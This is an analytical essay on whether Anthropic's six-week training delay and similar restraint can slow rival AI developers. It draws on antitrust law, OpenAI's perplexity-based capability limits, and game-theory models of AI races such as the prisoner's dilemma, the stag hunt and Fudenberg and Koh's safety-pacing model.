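Many people in AI safety thought the measures were too weak. Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because it would withhold great benefits and because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

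Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the delay. He argues that by competing for the lead, Anthropic encourages rivals to copy its safety practices but also to race toward superintelligence. He thinks the safety benefit does not justify the added racing, because even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what is needed. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set a good example without being in the lead.

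Anthropic's relations with safety advocates had worsened before the essay. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reports that on the day of the stock market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The delay met only a small part of what these critics wanted.

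Other critics think the industry should not slow down, or suspect its motives. Their objections to the July letter also apply to Amodei's essays. According to The AI Daily Brief, they accused the signatories of wanting regulation that would protect established companies, trying to look virtuous and being naive about China. They also asked why the companies needed the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Anthropic's delay of only six weeks partly addresses that last objection.

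### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published its own plan for limiting AI progress on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

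Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads two words of a sentence. Just before each one, it had given the correct word a probability of 1/2 and 1/8. Its perplexity is:

*1 ÷ √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4*

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

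A company could estimate before a training run whether the run would break the perplexity limit. Developers can calculate perplexity directly from the loss, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss accurately from much smaller models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought the measure would be easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

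The last objection is serious because models learn to predict text mainly in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can then make them much better at programming or research without improving their predictions. A company close to the limit could stop scaling up pretraining and put its computing power into reinforcement learning, which would make its models more capable while their perplexity stayed the same.

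OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree that the industry needs some kind of limit, but they don't agree on how to measure it. Kaplan's decision to publish figures is still useful, because companies can't negotiate a common limit without comparable data. It is also a small exception to Anthropic's usual secrecy about its research.

### Has any rival matched the delay?

OpenAI's proposal depends on an agreement that does not exist yet, so it does not match Anthropic's delay. A LessWrong commenter wrote, without giving a source, that safety problems had also forced OpenAI to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. Even if this is true, OpenAI was responding to its own problems rather than following Anthropic's example.

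Google seems to be emphasizing speed. Amodei wants to slow down the process of using AI to improve AI, but the day before his essay came out, Google DeepMind credited that process for the recent jump in its Gemini models, Constantin reports.

It is too early to conclude that rivals will not follow, since Anthropic announced the delay only days ago. A rival could also have postponed a training run without saying so, because companies keep their training schedules secret. But a secret delay would give Anthropic no reason to extend its own. Johnson understood Amodei to mean that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it.

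Anthropic has had more success promoting access for outside evaluators. In September it committed to giving them employee-like access, and according to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later called for similar steps across the industry. Letting evaluators in takes staff time and reduces secrecy, but a company can keep working on its next model.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law lets a company slow down its own work but restricts what it can agree to with competitors. If several companies agree to produce less or to stop improving their products, customers get less for their money and have no better alternative. Such an agreement can be illegal even if it is unwritten, but companies do not break the law just by making similar decisions independently.

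On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division under this law, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had effectively made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown.

To win, the subscribers would need to show an agreement, not just a shared opinion. Anthropic's decision to delay its own training does not prove one, particularly if no competitor does the same. But if another company now postponed a training run and said it was following Anthropic, the subscribers could present this as evidence. A rival that wanted to slow down would therefore be safer doing so quietly, or giving a reason unrelated to Anthropic.

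Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. In his September essay, he acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman, however, said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. Both may be right, since sharing a method for detecting dangerous behavior carries much less legal risk for companies than agreeing on when to train their next models.

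Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies would then know which conversations the government considers acceptable, but the guidance would not necessarily protect them from private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

A law that applied to every developer would avoid most of this problem, because companies would not need to agree on a rule among themselves. Amodei wants Congress to require the 60- to 90-day wait and to let the government block the training or use of models that are too dangerous. Johnson reports that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies may spend on AI research, but preferred to block models without adequate safeguards because this would reward companies for making their technology safer. Lifland favors the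 limit on computing power.

OpenAI's plan carries more legal risk than Anthropic's delay, because competitors would have to agree on how capable their products may become. Without a waiver or a law, the companies' lawyers may advise them not to sign.

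## When can one developer's restraint slow the others?

A developer that holds back alone can delay a race only until a rival reaches the same point without its help. To slow rivals for longer, it has to give them a reason to hold back too. Whether it can do that depends mainly on how dangerous rivals think racing is and whether they can check that the developer is waiting.

### Two pictures of the choice

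Perrigo reports that Amodei compared his decision to withhold the first Claude to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Here is the same game for two AI developers, A and B. The numbers are invented, and A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
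|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races either way, and so does B, although each would get 3 instead of 1 if both held back. A's restraint cannot slow B in this game and only raises B's payoff for racing from 1 to 5.

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone. The table below changes only the payoff for racing alone, from 5 to 2.

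| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each developer does best by doing what the other does. A prefers to hold back if it is confident that B will too, but it races if it expects B to race. One developer's restraint can therefore lead the other to hold back, but fear that the other will race can lead both to race.

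The prisoner's dilemma describes the 2022 decision well if the payoffs are only money, but less well if they include everything Amodei cared about, because a player in that game always races and he did not. He told Perrigo he wanted to "change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma."

OpenAI's rush to launch ChatGPT after hearing about Claude could have been a move in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. If it was a stag hunt, OpenAI launched because it expected Anthropic to. If it was a prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI would have launched a chatbot eventually, and the rumor only affected the timing.

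### How danger changes the game

Most people who write about the AI race call it a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the comparison for the July petition by AI company employees, who wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the same idea into a formula for competing economies:

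*security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability*

The positive number ψ (psi) measures the strength of the rivalry. An economy that pauses has less capability, while its rival's stays the same or grows. The pausing economy therefore loses security whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula has no term for a disaster that hurts everyone. The paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control over AI as a later one.

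Adding a disaster can turn the game into a stag hunt. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1, losing it is worth −1, a disaster is worth −4 to both developers, and nothing changes if both hold back. If the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability *q*, racing against a rival that holds back is worth:

*(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−4) = 1 − 5q*

That is more than zero only if *q* is below 20%, in which case each developer wants to race even if the other holds back. Above 20%, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. A developer that expects its rival to race will still race, because it would suffer the disaster anyway and racing at least gives it a chance of winning.

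Two companies developing the same technology can have different incentives to slow down because they estimate its risk differently. If one thinks the risk is 30% and the other 5%, the first would gladly join a mutual slowdown, while the second would take advantage of it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model of two countries, the choice between racing and pausing depends on the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled AI, uncertainty about the technology and the gap between the countries. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, companies want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, as in a stag hunt.

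*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies developing AI over time. Each can change its speed whenever it likes, from a standstill to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. There is no danger while safety research can handle the more advanced company's AI. Once that AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and it can become more likely as the gap grows.

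| Danger from racing | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Low | Racing |
| Medium | Either racing or keeping pace with safety research |
| High | Keeping pace with safety research, but not racing whatever happens |

At medium danger, the companies can get stuck in a race that neither wants. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company slightly ahead of its rival earns 0.3448 by racing, relative to its initial profits. If it slows down until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, it earns 0.3396. That is only about 1.5% less, but it is enough to make the company race. If the two started level and both kept pace with safety research, the same formulas would give each 0.40, or 16% more than racing.

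In this model, the leader loses its lead even if the slowdown succeeds, because it waits for the follower to catch up before both move at the speed of safety research. Restraint is easier when safety research is faster, because a company then gives up less growth by keeping pace with it.

Fear of disaster can also slow a company, even if no rival has promised restraint. Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause model training. The incident happened to OpenAI itself, so the pause is weak evidence about whether a rival's restraint would have had the same effect.

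### What makes holding back more attractive

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked how companies could escape a race to cut safety. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They start from the expected value of each choice. If *p* is the probability that the other company holds back, a company should hold back when:

*p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d*

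Here, *a* is the payoff when both hold back, *b* when the company holds back alone, *c* when it races alone and *d* when both race. With the payoffs in the stag hunt table, this becomes:

*3p > 2p + (1 − p), so p > 50%*

Each company will therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma table, racing is better for a company even when it is certain that the other will hold back (*p* = 100%).

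Askell and colleagues identify five changes that help:

- more confidence that others will hold back (a higher *p*)
- a larger benefit when everyone does (a higher *a*)
- a smaller loss from holding back alone (a higher *b*)
- a smaller gain from racing alone (a lower *c*)
- a worse result when everyone races (a lower *d*)

Legal liability, for example, reduces the gain from racing alone, since a company that rushes out a dangerous product may have to pay for the harm. Reducing that gain turned the first table into the second. If a company loses less by holding back alone, it also needs less confidence that its rival will hold back too. In the stag hunt, raising *b* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the confidence needed from 50% to 33%.

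Companies may lose less by going second than they fear. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers can learn from the first company's research and customers, and that some business research finds these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Anthropic's recovery among business customers after 2022 is one example.

Repeated contact also helps, because companies that keep releasing new models can reward a rival's restraint or retaliate if it rushes. This can make a prisoner's dilemma work more like a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues warn that the opposite happens if one company could suddenly leap years ahead. The race would then be closer to a single decisive round, with no later chance to retaliate.

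They also expect close competition to make cooperation harder. When two companies are almost level, either could take the lead by cutting testing slightly, so each has more to gain from breaking an understanding and more reason to expect the other to break it.

A laboratory experiment offers some evidence that people copy their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

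Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. They also tended to choose it more often when behind and less often when ahead, though the evidence for this was weaker. Setting the maximum risk at 90% instead of 60% had no clear effect.

If companies behave like the players, a leader's restraint could slow its rivals by giving them an example to copy and by leaving them less far behind. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after the hypotheses they had registered in advance failed. An unsafe choice in the experiment also endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

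### When knowing more is dangerous

A developer that holds back has to decide how much to tell its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) addresses this question with a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

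A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, *1 − e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, and that both know this. The stronger team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity:

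*(1.5 − 1.2) ÷ 1 = 0.3*

That gives the stronger team a score of 1.2. The weaker team could match this only by dropping every precaution. Disaster would then be certain if it won, so it has no reason to try. The stronger team wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. If its lead had been 1 or more, it could have been completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations that differ in what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1:

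| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they can't tell whether cutting a precaution would change who wins, so when there are only two teams, neither takes the risk. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If every team knows every team's capability, even a strong leader cuts precautions when it sees a rival close behind.

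Teams are always at least as safe knowing no one's capability, including their own, as they are with more information. But knowing their rivals' capabilities as well as their own can be safer than knowing only their own. If *µ* and enmity are both 0.5, two teams have a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both teams' capabilities. Teams that dislike each other less have less reason to react badly to what they learn.

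### Rumors and announcements

This model helps explain why the rumor about Claude did harm. The rumor suggested to OpenAI that a rival was close behind or slightly ahead, and in the model, such news makes teams cut precautions. A real rumor can be more harmful than the accurate information in the model because it may exaggerate how close a rival is or, as in 2022, leave out that the rival has decided to wait.

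An announcement of restraint can correct that last mistake, but it may also reveal how capable the developer is. If a company says it has built a model too powerful to release, rivals learn how far behind they are. A company that wants to avoid speeding up a race is safer saying that it will not start its next training run before January, since this mostly reveals its plans.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't let teams make promises. Each team chooses a safety level once and can't respond to the others afterwards. The paper does acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

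When companies can respond, secrecy becomes a bigger problem. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's progress stays hidden from its rival until the company deploys it some time later. Suppose both are supposed to keep pace with safety research, but one secretly races. With a constant medium risk above the safety limit, the formulas give the cheating company:

| When the rival finds out | Payoff from cheating | Payoff from keeping pace |
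|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.345 | 0.40 |
| Never | 0.417 | 0.40 |

A company gains from cheating only if it can hide it for long enough. At medium danger, the shared slowdown therefore holds only if the delay before deployment is short. At low danger it fails even with a short delay, and at high danger it holds even with a long one. *Racing to Ruin* also finds that when monitoring is poor, companies that would stop together if they could see each other clearly fall into a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will give up first.

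The 2013 and 2026 results seem to conflict because they apply to different situations. If a developer holds back alone and expects nothing in return, it should say as little as possible about what its model can do. If it wants rivals to hold back too, they need some way to check what it is doing.

Outside evaluators could verify a company's conduct without revealing its methods to competitors. Amodei calls evaluators with employee-like access the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator could, for example, confirm that a training run has not started while keeping the company's plans for it confidential.

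### What restraint needs in order to work

A developer acting alone can slow the others only with a real lead, few close rivals and a well-kept secret. To see how much each matters, suppose a developer has a finished model whose release today would start a race. Each rival will release a similar model at some point in the next *T* months, with every date equally likely. The developer waits until the first rival releases its model.

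With one rival, the average wait is half of *T*. With *n* rivals, the first one arrives sooner, after *T ÷ (n + 1)* months on average. There is also a probability *q* that rivals hear about the model immediately and rush, which halves the time until the first release. The average delay is then:

*T ÷ (n + 1) × (1 − q ÷ 2)*

| Situation (invented numbers) | *T* | Rivals | Chance of a leak | Average delay |
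|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead, one rival, no leak | 12 months | 1 | 0% | 6 months |
| Shorter lead | 4 months | 1 | 0% | 2 months |
| More rivals | 12 months | 5 | 0% | 2 months |
| Likely leak | 12 months | 1 | 80% | 3.6 months |
| All three problems | 4 months | 5 | 80% | 12 days |

Real rivals use similar methods and chips, so they tend to succeed or get stuck at similar times. Adding more of them would therefore shorten the delay somewhat less than this. But a leak could cut the delay by more than half, as the rumor about Claude may have done.

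An agreement among rivals can make up for a short lead. If every rival in the example agreed to wait six months longer and did so, the delay would grow by six months in every row, doubling in the first and becoming 16 times as long in the last. Agreements therefore matter most in a close race with many competitors, because that is where one company's restraint achieves least.

Agreements are also hardest to reach in such races. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked every AI company to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. According to Lawfare, this was because none could be confident that others would follow. That explanation treats the situation as a stag hunt, in which each player would cooperate if sure that the others would. But Amodei saw little point in a pause at the time, even if everyone joined, so lack of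 trust was not the only obstacle.

In June 2026, Anthropic said a pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", each able to verify that the others had stopped, according to a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

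A pause is also hard for rivals to match if they don't know why it began or what would end it. After Anthropic temporarily changed its pace in the summer of 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

Finally, the developer must not use the withheld AI to speed up its own research. If the AI made its researchers 20% faster, they would make as much progress in a six-month wait as they had previously made in 7.2 months. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, the danger depends on the most advanced AI that exists, so withholding that AI would not reduce the danger unless the developer also slowed its research.

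### Does waiting store up a bigger jump?

One objection to withholding is that progress continues in private, so the public eventually gets a larger jump in ability. If a developer improves its models by one unit a month and releases one every three months, each release is three units better than the last. If it releases nothing for nine months, the next release is nine units better.

The objection is strong against withholding a model while research continues at full speed, but weaker against delaying training. In one case from Fudenberg and Koh's example, safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development. If a developer keeps racing in private for six months, it makes six months' worth of progress while safety research makes three, so the gap grows by three months. If the developer stops for those six months, safety research narrows the gap by three months.

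AI progress can speed up after a pause and make up some of the lost time, because researchers keep having ideas and companies keep buying chips in the meantime. How much this matters depends on whether developers use the pause for safety work. A developer can make each jump in capability smaller by releasing several intermediate models after the pause, although this gives rivals more releases to react to.

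### Does the public need to use a model to prepare for it?

People who favor gradual release argue that society adapts to AI by using it. Schools, companies and governments find out what a weak model does badly before a stronger one arrives, as they could with ChatGPT in the months before GPT-4.

But a slower pace also gives people more time to adapt. Altman, who has long favored early releases, said in July 2026 that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios. Amodei argued in September that slowing down would allow time for public deliberation. Early release and a slower pace are compatible if developers release models they already understand and slow the development of more dangerous ones.

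A related objection is that secrecy keeps the public uninformed. Keeping Claude unreleased could not have drawn regulators' attention to the risks of AI as the release of ChatGPT did. Secrecy can also weaken the ordinary pressure on companies to make safer products because, as Askell and colleagues point out, customers can't reward safety if they can't judge how risky a product is.

A developer can tell people about a model without releasing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Axios reports that news of the model's hacking skills prompted the Trump administration to take on an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry while the public still could not use the model. But rivals learned about those skills at the same time as the government.

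Telling regulators and evaluators privately would give rivals less information, but the public would have to rely on a small group of officials to act on what they knew. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a model that could help someone carry out a serious attack. Secrecy is harder to justify for an ordinary chatbot like the first Claude, because people could learn about most of its dangers only by seeing how others used it.

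### Does restraint hand the lead to someone worse?

The most common objection is that a careful developer that slows down will lose its lead to a careless one. Quartz reported that Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, saying that a pause by one company would change who leads without starting the wider discussion that was needed. Others worry mainly about China, whose developers offer increasingly capable models that anyone can download.

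Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much restraint changes the odds. Suppose a careful developer has a 70% chance of leading at the critical moment and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it does. A careless rival has the other 30% chance of leading, and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is:

*0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%*

Now suppose that extra months of safety work reduce the careful developer's risk from 5% to 3%. If the wait does not change the careless rival's chance of leading, the total risk falls to 8.1%. If the wait raises that chance to 50%, the total risk rises to 11.5%. With these invented numbers, waiting reduces the total risk as long as the rival's chance of leading stays below about 38%.

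A delay is therefore fairly easy to defend if it is much shorter than the developer's lead, but harder to defend if it is long. This is why Anthropic's six-week delay can be consistent with its June argument. Amodei believes the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, though in the passage StanislavKrym shared, he still called six weeks "very substantial" in a race that close.

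But every developer can use this argument, and most of them probably think they are the careful one. If they all keep racing to stop someone worse from winning, they produce the outcome in the bottom right corner of both tables. The argument also leaves out the harm a developer can do by staying in front, because a leader makes its rivals hurry. Amodei and Mowshowitz both acknowledge this effect.

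A developer or country can also reduce its risk by making its restraint conditional. Lifland wants an American pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. The pause would then use up some of the American lead, but not all of it.

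In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a harsher threat can sustain a slowdown. Both companies keep pace with safety research, and if either one ever stops doing so, both race forever. The threat works in the model because the companies observe each other's progress without error. Among real companies, a false rumor could set off the permanent race. Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness, so that a mistake or misunderstanding does not permanently end cooperation.
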